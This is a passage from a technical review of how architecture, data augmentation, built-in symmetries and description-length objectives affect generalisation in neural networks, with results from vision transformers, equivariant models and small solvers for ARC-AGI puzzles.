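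They also calculated how best to divide additional computing power between training examples and weights. For a fully connected network, the optimal number of examples grows as the 0.65th power of computing power, and the optimal number of weights as the 0.35th. With ten times the computing power, the network should therefore have about 4.5 times as many examples but only 2.2 times as many weights. For transformers, both should grow by a factor of about 3.2. The fully connected network, which has less built-in structure, needs to use more of its computing power on data.

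#### Transformers with and without patches

Vision transformers are the best-known case of data replacing structure. In the original experiments, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2021) pretrained transformers and convolutional networks on datasets of different sizes. *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) reports that the convolutional ResNet did better after pretraining on the smaller datasets, but the transformer overtook it as the datasets grew. The crossover came at 14 to 300 million images. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) reports that ResNets later reached similar accuracy with modern training methods, so part of the transformer's lead came from how the ResNets had been trained.

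Ebtekar and colleagues cite this history in favour of general methods, noting that designs with weaker built-in structure have largely replaced convolutional networks. But a vision transformer still has some built-in structure. It usually cuts an image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, which assumes locality, and it processes every patch with the same weights.

Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024), in *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches*, removed the first assumption by treating each pixel as a token. Nothing in the transformer's design indicated which pixels were neighbours, and it had to learn from scratch what each position meant. It reached 86.4% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 83.7% for the same transformer with patches of 2 × 2 pixels. On a low-resolution version of ImageNet, the largest model reached 76.9% without patches and 75.6% with them.

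The pixel transformer's result seriously challenges the idea that fully connected networks do worse because they lack built-in information about the pixel layout. The pixel transformer lacks it too, yet it scored 36 points higher on CIFAR-100 than Bachmann and colleagues' fully connected network did when trained from scratch. Their training methods also differed, so architecture may not account for all of the gap. The theory is consistent with the pixel transformer's result, because 50,000 examples are far more than the bound for shuffles requires.

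The pixel transformer still shares weights, applying the same ones to every pixel. Neyshabur found that sharing added little once a network had locality, and Nguyen and colleagues found that locality was unnecessary in a network with sharing. The two assumptions may partly substitute for each other, so that a network does badly mainly when it lacks both.

Another of Nguyen and colleagues' experiments fits this explanation. They shuffled nearly all the pixels of each ImageNet picture before cutting it into patches, and accuracy fell from 82.8% to 57.6%. When they instead removed all information about the positions of the patches, it fell only to 81.2%. They suspect that shuffling lowers accuracy so much because it destroys both locality and the benefit of sharing weights across patches. Once the pixels are mixed up, the same weights no longer mean the same thing in different patches.

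#### Where the gap stands now

Differences between convolutional networks and transformers persist even after very large-scale pretraining. In *nnFoundation*, Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026) pretrained one model of each kind on 2.1 million three-dimensional medical scans and tested them on a wide range of tasks. Across 34 datasets, the convolutional model did better at segmentation, which means marking the exact outline of an organ or tumour. The transformer did better at retrieving similar scans and writing reports. It also had the best average rank in classification, though its lead over the strongest earlier models was within the margin of error.

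Harsy and colleagues conclude that pretraining accentuates the strengths of each architecture. Which architecture does better depends on whether the answer requires precise local detail or information from the whole scan. If the difference were only that one architecture had a stronger preference for simple functions, we would expect that architecture to lead on most tasks.

With small labelled datasets, how well transformers compare with convolutional networks depends heavily on pretraining. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026), on leukaemia detection, cites consistent findings that compact transformers do worse than fine-tuned convolutional networks on small and medium-sized medical datasets. But in *SpiderNets* (2025), a study of predicting how frightening people find pictures of spiders, pretrained transformers offered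 a good balance of accuracy and data efficiency with only a few hundred labelled images. Pretraining seems able to supply much of the bias that the transformer architecture lacks.

Removing structure can also greatly increase the computing power needed for training. *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining* (2025) estimates that a transformer trained to predict images one pixel at a time would need about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to reach 80% on ImageNet. Established methods need 2.1 × 10²⁰ to 4.6 × 10²⁰, roughly 2,000 to 5,000 times less. The training objectives also differ, so structure isn't the only cause of the gap. The paper identifies computing power, not data, as the bottleneck and predicts that such training will become feasible within five years. Solomonoff's prior doesn't take the required computing power into account.

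### Tables as pictures, and a mixture of two networks

Goldblum and colleagues offer two experiments in support of a general bias. In the first, they took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, and turned each row into an image with one feature per pixel. Neighbouring pixels had no particular relationship, yet a small convolutional network learned to classify the images well. The researchers also compressed the trained networks and applied a version of the Occam bound. The resulting limits on the error were close to the measured errors, so they attribute the networks' success on tables almost entirely to a preference for simple solutions.

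The experiment shows that a convolutional network's bias is useful for more than images. Ivan's shuffled photographs support this, since the convolutional network still classified 57.3% of them correctly, when guessing would score 10%. But we would need to compare it with other architectures to know whether convolution helped or hurt on the tables. The bound explains why a network that found a compressible solution didn't overfit, but not why one architecture finds a better solution than another on the same photographs, which was the subject of Artemy's objection.

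The second experiment addresses the common advice to use a small, specialised model when data are scarce and a large, flexible one when they are plentiful. Goldblum and colleagues trained GoogLeNet, a fairly small convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a large vision transformer. They then combined the two networks' outputs:

c × (transformer's output) + (1 − c) × (GoogLeNet's output).

A penalty proportional to c² favoured GoogLeNet unless the transformer fitted the data better. The comparison was repeated with Swin-B, a transformer with more built-in locality.

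| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.84% | 75.16% | 69.78% |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.02% | 48.14% | 81.07% |
| Swin-B | 74.71% | 64.20% | 83.58% |
| GoogLeNet + ViT-B/16 | 93.86% | 71.99% | 81.09% |
| GoogLeNet + Swin-B | 93.76% | 75.36% | 83.15% |

The mixtures performed nearly as well as the better of their two components in almost every case. The main exception was CIFAR-100, where the mixture with ViT-B/16 scored three points below GoogLeNet alone. So one learner can work well on both small and large datasets without anyone choosing the model by hand. This agrees with the theory of mixtures, in which choosing between two equally weighted predictors adds only one bit to the code length.

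However, the experiment relies on specific biases. Both networks were already trained when the researchers combined them, and the mixture learned only the number c. Goldblum and colleagues treat GoogLeNet as the simpler option, but it is also the one with convolution built in, so on CIFAR-10 the soft preference for simplicity was in effect a soft preference for an architecture designed for images. The experiment supports choosing automatically between good designs, but does not show whether a general learner could do without them.

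### Short programs that a transformer can't run

Architecture also determines which simple functions a network can compute at all. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups and we receive a list of swaps, such as "exchange cups 2 and 5". A short loop can find the ball by going through the list and updating one number, the ball's position, whether there are ten swaps or ten million.

A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it does a fixed number of processing steps before it answers, however long the input is. If a task calls for 1,000 swaps in sequence, a 12-layer model can't carry them out one at a time. It has to combine many of them in each layer, and a method that works for short inputs may fail on longer ones. Goldblum and colleagues cite experiments in which transformers failed at simple recursive problems or learned shortcuts that generalised poorly. They conclude that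 limited computation per input prevents transformers from implementing many simple algorithms that would generalise well.

Letting the model write out intermediate steps relaxes this limit, because each new token gives it another round of computation. In the cups example, it could write down the ball's position after every swap. Ebtekar and colleagues see such reasoning modes as part of a move towards general computation. Goldblum and colleagues note that a transformer can still process only a limited amount of text at once, so even with written steps it isn't a universal computer.

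## What does data augmentation add, and can it replace built-in structure?

Data augmentation trains a network to ignore changes that leave the right answer the same. In one experiment with photographs, it helped as much as tripling the dataset. It can often replace structure built into the architecture, but a network trained this way usually learns to ignore these changes only approximately. How well it learns this also depends on its architecture.

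### A short rule with a large effect

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training examples. Augmentation replaces each example's loss with an average over altered copies of it. Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, write the new objective as

(1/m) × the sum over examples i of [the average over g of loss(w, g(xᵢ), yᵢ)],

where w stands for the weights, m is the number of examples, xᵢ and yᵢ are an input and its label, and g is a transformation from a set G. If G consists of mirroring the photograph and leaving it alone, each photograph's loss is the mean of the losses on the original and on the mirror image. When G is large, engineers draw a few random transformations instead of computing the full average.

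The rule that mirroring an image doesn't change its label takes very few bits to write. In PyTorch's vision library, the command is `RandomHorizontalFlip()`, which has 22 characters, or 176 bits at 8 bits each. Listing 53 CIFAR-10 labels takes about as many bits, treating all ten classes as equally likely.

But the rule excludes a huge number of functions. Suppose there are 1,024 possible pictures, which form 512 mirror pairs, and each picture needs a yes-or-no label. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to label them, but only 2⁵¹² give both members of every pair the same label. Each labelled picture therefore settles two cases instead of one. If G has |G| members, one example can settle up to |G| cases, so the learner may need only 1/|G| as many examples. (This assumes that G is a group, which means that undoing or combining its transformations always gives another member of G.)

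Adding mirrored copies of pictures helps less when some pictures are their own mirror images, or when the network already treats a picture and its copy alike. Similarly, shifting photographs by a few pixels should help a convolutional network less than a fully connected one, because convolution already builds in much of the symmetry under shifts.

Tahmasebi, Weber and Jegelka (2026), in *Data Augmentation*, calculate the gain for a classical family of methods that estimate a function by fitting r coefficients. Without augmentation, the expected squared error is proportional to r/n for n examples. Augmentation with the whole group G reduces it to r_inv/n, where r_inv is the number of coefficients that an invariant function needs. For example, suppose the function is a polynomial in x that has the same value at x and −x. A polynomial of degree 5 has six coefficients, but an invariant one needs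 only three, for 1, x² and x⁴, so the gain is a factor of two, which equals the size of the group, |G|. A polynomial of degree 2 has three coefficients and an invariant one needs two, so the gain is only 1.5.

Tahmasebi and colleagues also show that a random subset of the group is usually enough. If the engineer applies |S| randomly chosen transformations to every example, the error is at most on the order of

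r_inv/n + r/(n|S|).

For example, ten items can be reordered in 3,628,800 ways. If r is 1,000 and r_inv is 10, the two terms are equal after 100 random reorderings, and using all the others could at most halve the bound. Exact invariance takes much more computation, because when the family of functions is rich enough, only averaging over the entire group achieves it.

### When a transformation does harm

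A transformation that changes the right answer introduces errors that more data can't remove. Bouyahia and colleagues give the example of rotating handwritten digits, which can turn a 6 into something very like a 9. Suppose an engineer turns half the digits upside down and keeps their labels. The same shape is then labeled 6 about half the time and 9 the other half, so the network can only guess between them. If 6s and 9s make up a fifth of the digits, guessing gives the wrong answer for about a tenth of all digits, however large the dataset.

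Milder mismatches between augmented and real data also matter. Bouyahia and colleagues prove an upper bound on the gap between a network's loss on the augmented training data and its loss on new, unaltered data. Separate terms measure how far augmentation moves the training data from the real data, how much the trained weights depend on the particular examples, and how much they depend on the particular transformations drawn. Stronger transformations can make the weights depend less on individual examples, but they move the data further from reality. The term for this shift does not shrink as examples are added, whereas the term for dependence on the examples is divided by √m, where m is the number of examples. This suggests that strong, unrealistic alterations help most when data are scarce.

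### How many examples is augmentation worth?

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues had already found that pattern in photographs in *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?* (2022). They trained ResNet-18 on subsets of CINIC-10, a larger dataset in the style of CIFAR-10, and fitted curves of accuracy against the number of images, with and without augmentation. They used these curves to estimate how many extra images a network trained without augmentation would need to match one trained with it, and took that number as the augmentation's value.

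With 50,000 images, a policy called TrivialAug was worth about 100,000 extra ones. TrivialAug applies one random alteration from a list of 14, such as a change of contrast or a rotation, along with random flips and crops. Its value fell quickly as the dataset grew. Flips alone were worth less on small datasets, but by the fitted curves they still help with up to 350,000 images. (CINIC-10 has fewer images than that, so this figure is an extrapolation.)

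These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that networks approximate Solomonoff's ideal learner. A program that trains a network with flips is only 176 bits longer than one that trains the same network without them. An ideal learner considers both programs, so the bound on how far its total loss can exceed the network's is only 176 bits larger with flips than without, or 0.0035 bits per label over 50,000 labels. It would therefore gain almost nothing from being told about mirror images. Real networks do benefit from flips, so ordinary training evidently fails to exploit a very short rule that fits the data.

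Augmentation also helps in ways unrelated to encoding a correct rule. In another of Geiping and colleagues' experiments, each of ten categories consisted of rotated versions of a single photograph. Training on flipped or cropped versions improved accuracy on new rotations, even though such versions never occur in the data, and random crops helped a great deal. The extra copies did no harm because a cropped photograph, unlike an upside-down 6, doesn't resemble a member of another category. Geiping and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to randomness, which keeps the weight updates varied late in training and leads to weights that can be changed slightly without increasing the loss much.

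Augmentation can help even more when the test images differ from the training images. On test photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage, strong augmentation raised accuracy more than almost any number of extra undamaged training photographs.

#### Vision transformers

In *How to train your ViT?*, Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) trained vision transformers on ImageNet's 1.3 million images using both augmentation and regularisation, which here means methods such as switching off random parts of the network during training. These transformers performed about as well as the same models trained without augmentation or regularisation on a version of ImageNet with roughly ten times as many images.

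Both routes to the same accuracy took roughly the same amount of computation, so the saving was only in images. When Steiner and colleagues moved to the larger dataset without increasing computation, augmentation and regularisation lowered the accuracy of all but the largest models. With ten times the computation, both helped more of the models, though augmentation helped much more often than regularisation.

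Augmentation also had limits on very small datasets. With about 3,000 pet photographs, no amount of training from scratch came close to the accuracy of a transformer pretrained on a large dataset.

#### Self-supervised learning

Self-supervised networks learn from images without labels. DINOv2, for example, learns to represent different crops of the same picture similarly. Training usually also flips, blurs and recolours the crops at random, and researchers had widely believed that such methods depend on these hand-designed alterations. Earlier methods lost 13 to 28 percentage points on ImageNet without them.

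Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024), in *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*, separated two possible reasons why these alterations help. Altering each crop of a picture independently forces the network to ignore colour and blur, but it also makes the dataset more varied. The researchers applied the same alterations to all the crops of a picture, which keeps the variety without forcing the network to ignore the changes. Compared with altering each crop independently, this lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 points after pretraining on ImageNet, by 1.0 after pretraining on the roughly ten times larger version, and by 0.4 after pretraining on 142 million images.

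With 142 million images, dropping every alteration except cropping and hiding parts of the picture lowered accuracy only from 84.4% to 83.4%. The loss was much larger with the smallest dataset, which suggests that hand-designed alterations mostly made up for a shortage of images. Dropping them improved results on most of the satellite and medical datasets tested. On other unfamiliar tasks the effect varied, with a gain of 4.8 points for traffic signs and a loss of 3.2 points for company logos.

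This supports the view that data can replace a specific bias, but the method still assumes that two crops of one photograph are related. The gap between training with and without the hand-designed alterations also widened in larger networks, from 0.6 points in the smaller ones to 1.5 in the largest.

### Building the symmetry in

An engineer can also guarantee a symmetry through the architecture. The simplest way is to run the network on every transformed copy of an input and average the outputs. If the right answer is the same for every copy and all copies are equally likely to occur, averaging can't raise the mean squared error.

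Suppose the right output for a picture and its mirror image is 1, and a network gives 1.3 and 0.9. The squared errors are 0.09 and 0.01, with a mean of 0.05. The average output is 1.1, with a squared error of only 0.01. The difference of 0.04 is the mean squared distance of the two outputs from their average. In general,

network's error = error of its averaged outputs + variation among its outputs for copies of the same input.

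Augmented training usually reduces this variation without removing it. *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* (Adly, 2026) cites a 2021 theorem by Bryn Elesedy and Sheheryar Zaidi that equivariant models generalise strictly better than augmented ones. But the calculation above compares a network with its own average. We can't use it to predict which of two separately trained networks will do better, because a constraint also changes which solution training reaches.

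Augmentation has sometimes outperformed built-in invariance on small datasets. Geiping and colleagues compared augmentation with three ways of making a network exactly invariant to flips. The augmented network did better with small and medium numbers of photographs, but the invariant networks caught up as the number grew.

Gerhartz, Lippmann and Hamprecht (2025), in *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization*, found something similar with molecules from QM9, a standard dataset. Rotating a molecule does not change its energy. Their equivariant network gives each atom its own set of axes, which turn with the molecule, so the network's description of the atom's surroundings stays the same. For comparison, they trained the same network with one random set of axes shared by all atoms, which amounts to augmentation with random rotations.

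For both molecular properties that Gerhartz and colleagues tested, the equivariant network's error fell faster than the augmented network's as training data increased. Yet with the fewest training molecules, the augmented network sometimes had the lower error. This is surprising because a built-in symmetry should matter most when there are few examples to learn it from. Gerhartz and colleagues don't establish the cause, but one possible explanation is the extra randomness that Geiping and colleagues measured.

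Built-in symmetry also doesn't guarantee a low error. Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, studies networks that predict how a physical scene will change and proves that exact equivariance makes their error the same in every orientation. Rotating the scene rotates both the prediction and the true outcome, so the distance between them stays the same. In small experiments, Wang trained networks on a limited range of orientations and tested them on others. An ordinary network's error was typically 13 to 17 times as large in the worst new orientation, while the equivariant network's error didn't change.

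In the three-dimensional test, the equivariant network's error was 0.43 in every orientation, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. When Wang trained the ordinary network with random rotations from the whole group, this augmentation removed most of the difference between familiar and new orientations, but the error in new ones was still 1.06 to 1.46 times the error in familiar ones.

### A test with the wrong symmetry

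A constraint might help only because it makes a network less flexible. To check this, Adly built a task with a known symmetry and compared the correct constraint with a wrong one of the same size. Each input is a point in a ring. The labels alternate around the ring in a pattern that repeats n times, so rotating a point by 360/n degrees leaves its label unchanged. The equivariant network averages its outputs over the n correct rotations. The wrong-symmetry network also averages over n rotations, but uses only 0.7 times the correct angle. For n = 4, it rotates points by 63 degrees instead of 90, so it often averages over points with opposite labels.

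Adly counted how many examples each network needed to reach 80% accuracy. In theory, the unconstrained network should need n times as many as the equivariant one. Adly measured the exchange rate, which is the slope of the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the two counts against the base-2 logarithm of n. A rate of 1 matches the theory, and a rate of 0 means that the ratio doesn't grow with n. For n = 12, the unconstrained network needed 6,400 examples, 16 times as many as the equivariant network's 400.

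| Comparison | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Correct symmetry against none, allowing for the choice of n only | 1.28 | 0.92 to 2.05 |
| Correct symmetry against none, allowing also for random variation between runs | 1.28 | −0.63 to 1.72 |
| Correct symmetry against none, with finer steps in the number of examples | −0.82 | −4.82 to 1.71 |
| Wrong symmetry against none | −0.77 | −1.93 to 1.48 |
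| Correct symmetry against wrong | 1.97 | 0.79 to 3.26 |

The clearest result is that the correct symmetry beat the wrong one, since the interval for that comparison excludes zero. Adly also concludes that a wrong symmetry is worse than none. The estimate of −0.77 is consistent with this, but its interval contains zero, so the experiment doesn't establish it.

The evidence for the predicted rate of 1 is weaker still. The second interval in the table comes from a rerun with new random seeds and also contains zero. In that rerun, the equivariant network needed 1,600 examples for n = 12 instead of 400. The estimated rate in the rerun fell from about 0.96 at a target accuracy of 70% to 0.14 at 85%. Adly chose the measure after seeing the first results and calls the study exploratory.

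Adly also trained a network with data augmentation, using all n rotated copies of each example. When it was tested on one copy at a time, the network failed to reach 80% accuracy for larger values of n, regardless of the number of examples. When Adly also averaged its predictions over the n rotations at test time, its accuracy exactly matched the equivariant network's at every stage of training.

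This match was inevitable, because Adly's version of augmentation averages the network's outputs before computing the loss, as the equivariant network does. The usual objective computes a loss for each copy and then averages the losses. Suppose positive outputs mean "yes", the right answer is "yes", and the network gives 3 for one copy and −1 for another. The average is 1, which is correct, so Adly's training does little to correct the −1. The usual objective gives that copy a large loss. The failure on single copies is therefore weak evidence about ordinary augmentation.

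### When do the two methods coincide?

For the coefficient-fitting methods that Tahmasebi and colleagues study, augmenting the data gives exactly the same result as averaging the fitted function's outputs over the same transformations. For neural networks, the two methods give the same result only under special conditions.

One condition is averaging over many networks. *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Dong, Flinth and Gerken, 2026) builds on earlier proofs that an infinite collection of networks, started from different random weights and trained on augmented data, gives exactly equivariant predictions on average. The reasoning resembles the argument about shuffled pixels in fully connected networks. If every setting of the weights has an equally likely counterpart that treats rotated inputs as the first setting treats the originals, training on every rotated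 copy favours neither. Their biases towards particular orientations then cancel in the average, even if no individual network is equivariant.

Training many networks takes a lot of computation, so Dong and colleagues prove a similar result for Bayesian networks, which learn a probability distribution over weights in a single training run. The average prediction is exactly equivariant if the starting distribution has the symmetry, the augmented data include the whole group, and the rearrangements of the weights preserve distances and volumes. In practice, we estimate that average from a limited number of sampled networks. Their bound on the resulting error is inversely proportional to the square root of this number, so halving the bound takes four times as many samples.

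### AlphaFold 3 and learned symmetries

Protein structure prediction provides the best-known example of moving from built-in to learned symmetry. If we rotate a protein, its predicted structure should rotate with it, a property called equivariance. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind released in 2021, has this property built into its architecture. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, drops this constraint and relies on randomly rotated and shifted training examples instead. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes this change as a notable example of a wider trend in scientific machine learning.

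They give several general reasons for the trend. Exactly equivariant layers are harder to implement and scale up, and the constraint is too strict if noise or other imperfections make the symmetry only approximate. Augmentation works with standard transformers. Gerhartz and colleagues built an equivariant molecular network that ran about four to five times as fast as a widely used equivariant transformer, so some of the computing time comes from how engineers build the symmetry in.

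Santos-Escriche and colleagues tested which symmetries a small transformer can learn this way. They trained it to classify three-dimensional shapes, each given as a set of points, and varied the number of transformed copies per shape. The transformer learned to ignore shifts, rotations and changes of scale from relatively few copies. On a dataset of everyday objects, combinations of these were harder to learn. Transformations that change angles, such as stretching and shearing, were harder still, and accuracy remained lower even with many copies.

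The trained networks had found a different method for each of the easy symmetries:

- **Rotation.** Attention compares two points x and y through a score of the form xᵀBy, where B is a table of learned weights. If B is a multiple of the identity matrix, the score depends only on the points' lengths and the angle between them, which rotation leaves unchanged. The learned tables need not have exactly this form, but the attention patterns barely changed when the researchers rotated a shape.
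- **Shifts.** Attention concentrated on one landmark point, and its output tended to oppose the original coordinates. This fits a method that subtracts the landmark's position, which leaves relative positions that a shift can't alter.
- **Scale.** Layer normalisation largely removes the effect of making a shape bigger or smaller.

These methods also worked for shifts and changes of scale larger than any in training. A simpler network called DeepSets, which processes each point separately before combining them, did much worse with the same augmentation. Its accuracy fell almost to random guessing on shifts larger than those in training. PointNet, which has a component designed to reorient shapes, did slightly better than the transformer on rotations. How well the three networks learned the same rule from augmentation depended on their architecture.

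Program length doesn't explain why the transformer learns some symmetries more easily than others. Code that multiplies a shape's coordinates by a random matrix is shorter than code that first turns the matrix into a rotation, yet the transformer needs far fewer transformed copies to learn to ignore rotations. Part of the reason may be that there are fewer possible rotations, since a rotation has only three free numbers and a general three-dimensional matrix has nine. But a transformer also needs very little adjustment to make its attention scores unaffected by rotations, and it has no equally direct way to make them unaffected by shears.

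## What happens when a learner is built to minimise description length?

Several groups have built learners that directly minimise description length, and some of these learners generalise from very few examples. This doesn't show that simplicity alone is enough to learn from so little data, because the designers also built in structure that suits the task. Where they built in less, ordinary training often failed to find the short solution.

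### Learning from a single puzzle

CompressARC is a network built to minimise description length. It solves visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark that François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must then produce the missing output for a new input grid, with two guesses and every pixel correct. Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, train a new network with 76,000 weights on each puzzle, using no other data, which takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on a single graphics card. CompressARC solves 20% of the 400 evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the 400 easier training puzzles.

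Liao and Gu start from the idea of finding the shortest program that prints the whole puzzle, with any output allowed for the missing grid. A program that lists the pixels one by one is long, and nothing determines what it prints there. A program that uses the hidden rule can be much shorter, and the same rule fills in the answer.

Searching through all programs isn't feasible, so Liao and Gu fix most of the program in advance and search only for the numbers in it. The program works as follows:

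1. Draw a block of random numbers, z.
2. Pass z through the network, which gives a probability for each colour at each pixel of every grid, including the missing one.
3. Correct any errors in the known grids.

Gradient descent then adjusts the network's weights and the distribution of z to reduce

KL(distribution of z, standard bell curve) + log loss on the known grids.

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is roughly the number of bits needed to specify z. A number in z that is simply drawn from the standard bell curve takes no bits. Fixing it at about 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1, takes about 3.3 bits. The second term is the number of bits needed for the corrections. For a 10 × 10 grid with ten colours, that is 332 bits if the network gives all ten colours equal probability in every cell, but less than 2 if it gives every correct colour a probability of 0.99.

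In one puzzle, the input is a grid of empty boxes, and the right colour for each outer box depends on its direction from the centre. The network stores z in 18 tables, each for a different combination of features such as rows, columns, colours and directions. During training, the information in all but four of these tables fell to zero. Liao and Gu decoded those four and found that they held the positions of the lines between the boxes and a list matching colours to directions. A person might describe the puzzle in a similar way. The list takes up bits only once, however many grids use it, so the shortest description of the known grids also gives the right colours for the missing one.

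The search sometimes loses information needed to find the answer. In some repeat runs, one of the four tables also fell to zero, and the network then usually failed. Liao and Gu never saw a table recover.

### How much does the objective contribute?

CompressARC doesn't minimise the length of its whole program, because the loss leaves out the weights. At 32 bits each, its 76,000 weights take 2.4 million bits, while listing every pixel of a puzzle with eight 30 × 30 grids takes only about 24,000. Liao and Gu call the omission "somewhat reckless" and think correcting it might improve the results. In their blog post on the method, they derive the missing term, which is approximately a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. They also found that it worked well to give errors in the known grids more influence than the bits in z.

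Information can therefore move into the weights, where it doesn't count towards the description length. This seems to have happened with a puzzle about drawing a box around a shape. Between steps 600 and 1,000 of 2,000 training steps, the table that described individual pixels lost much of its information, yet the answer stayed the same. Liao and Gu believe the network had memorised the information in its weights.

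An ordinary network could exploit this much further by storing every known grid in its weights and leaving z empty. CompressARC makes that difficult by using a network that is equivariant to reordering the examples, swapping colours other than black (which usually serves as the background), and rotating or flipping the grids. If z contains no information, the network can't treat red differently from blue, or one example differently from another. Breaking any of these symmetries requires information in z, which adds to the loss.

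The objective and the architecture thus depend on each other, so we can't divide the 20% between them. Liao and Gu's main comparison doesn't separate their effects either. They trained a U-Net, a standard convolutional network for turning one image into another, on the known pairs of each puzzle. It solved three of the 400 evaluation puzzles (0.75%). But the U-Net lacked both the description-length objective and the special architecture, and it automatically scored zero on puzzles whose input and output grids differed in size. Training CompressARC's own network without the penalty on z would be a better test of the objective.

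Giving the U-Net some of the same symmetries through augmentation lowered its score on the training puzzles from 2.5% to 1%. So the symmetries alone, at least when learned from altered copies, don't explain the result.

The designers' choice of operations also matters. The network's layers can add up values along a row or column, shift a grid by one pixel, or carry the largest value seen so far across the grid in one of eight directions. Liao and Gu designed these layers to give the network particular abilities and used the training puzzles to improve them. CompressARC can crop a grid, fill in missing parts of a pattern and connect dots with lines. It can't count, rotate shapes, move them long distances or repeat an operation many times. All of these have short Python programs, so CompressARC's failures on them reflect the language in which it measures simplicity.

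Programs with no learned weights have also done well on these puzzles. Liao and Gu list a brute-force search over hand-written rules that scored 40% on a private set of puzzles, which is not the set used to test CompressARC. The earlier *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (2021) applied the description-length principle without a neural network, using hand-designed models of a grid's contents. In both cases, people supplied the vocabulary for describing the rules.

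Liao and Gu justify their elaborate architecture on the grounds that it appears only once in a program that prints all the puzzles, so its length is spread across them, as in the earlier example with 100 tasks.

### The same symmetries, learned from copies

Two other small networks solve more ARC puzzles than CompressARC, and both rely on augmentation. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which the Singapore company Sapient published in June 2025, has 27 million weights. It has two connected modules, a slow one meant for planning and a fast one meant for detail. Sapient reported a score of 41% on the public evaluation puzzles.

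ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, investigated the source of this performance in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32% on a set of hidden puzzles. When the researchers replaced its two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, without tuning it for the task, the score on the public puzzles stayed within about five points of the original.

A loop that feeds the model's predicted grid back into the network for repeated refinement mattered more. Allowing one refinement instead of none raised the score by 13 points, and allowing eight passes in total doubled it. Most of this benefit came from refining during training. When both were tested on a single pass, a model trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with only one.

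Augmentation was also essential. The original model trained on up to 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle, made by rotating it, flipping it and swapping its colours. A puzzle with black and five other colours has 5! × 8 = 960 such versions if black stays fixed. ARC Prize found that 300 versions gave almost the same score as the full set and that 30 came within 4% of it. This finding resembles the result by Tahmasebi and colleagues that a random subset of a symmetry group is usually enough.

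The model also learned mostly from the puzzles it was about to solve. It trained on the known pairs of the 400 evaluation puzzles along with 560 other puzzles. When trained without the other 560, it still scored 31%. ARC Prize concludes that the method is fundamentally similar to CompressARC, because both use gradient descent to encode a program for each puzzle in a network's weights. It speculates that training on one evaluation puzzle at a time would lower the score to about CompressARC's level, but did not test this.

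The Hierarchical Reasoning Model isn't explicitly trained to minimise description length. If ARC Prize's guess is correct, a model can reach this level of performance without an explicit penalty on description length, and built-in symmetries and augmented copies are two ways to supply much of the same knowledge.

The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, simplifies the design to a single network with 7 million weights that repeatedly refines its answer. ARC Prize reports scores of about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles from 2025. In the version that ARC Prize verified, voting over 1,000 predictions for altered copies of a puzzle raises accuracy by 10.75 percentage points over a single guess. The model also needs a label that identifies each puzzle, and its accuracy falls to zero if the label is blank or random. At test time, most of the final accuracy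 comes from the first refinement step rather than from further recursion.

### The present ARC results

Other networks trained only on ARC puzzles have since done about as well as these two on ARC-AGI-1, or better. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer that learns all the puzzles together and represents each one with a learned set of numbers. Vakde had derived this approach from the description-length principle in an earlier post, *Why all ARC-AGI solvers fail today (and how to fix them)*. If the puzzles share one set of weights, their common structure needs to be described only once. Liao and Gu had suggested sharing weights in this way as an improvement to CompressARC.

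*ARC Is a Vision Problem* (Hu, 2026) places ARC grids on a larger canvas and treats them as images, so a standard vision transformer can use assumptions that suit pictures. The method scores 60.4% when it combines several models, after training on ARC data and then adapting to each new puzzle.

The best current systems on ARC-AGI-2 score far higher than all these small networks. The top score in the 2025 competition was 24%, according to the organisers' technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). In the 2026 results, released on December 4, four teams passed 85% on the private puzzles, and Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. It runs several copies of a pretrained language model with 176 billion weights. The copies write programs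 to transform the grids and test those programs on the known pairs.

| Learner | Training data | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | One puzzle | 0.75% | |
| CompressARC | One puzzle | 20% | 4% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 960 puzzles with altered copies | 41% public, 32% hidden | 2% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | ARC puzzles with altered copies | 45% | 8% |
| Vakde's transformer | All the public puzzles together | 44% | 7% |
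| Hu's vision transformer | ARC puzzles | 60.4% | |
| Frieder's agents | Large-scale pretraining | | 87.22% |

These scores come from different sets of puzzles and very different amounts of computation, so small differences between them mean little. The large gap on ARC-AGI-2 doesn't refute the simplicity view, because Frieder's agents also search for programs that fit a few examples. But they search with a language model that already contains a lot of knowledge about which programs are worth trying. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary design and training choices, not to any single component.

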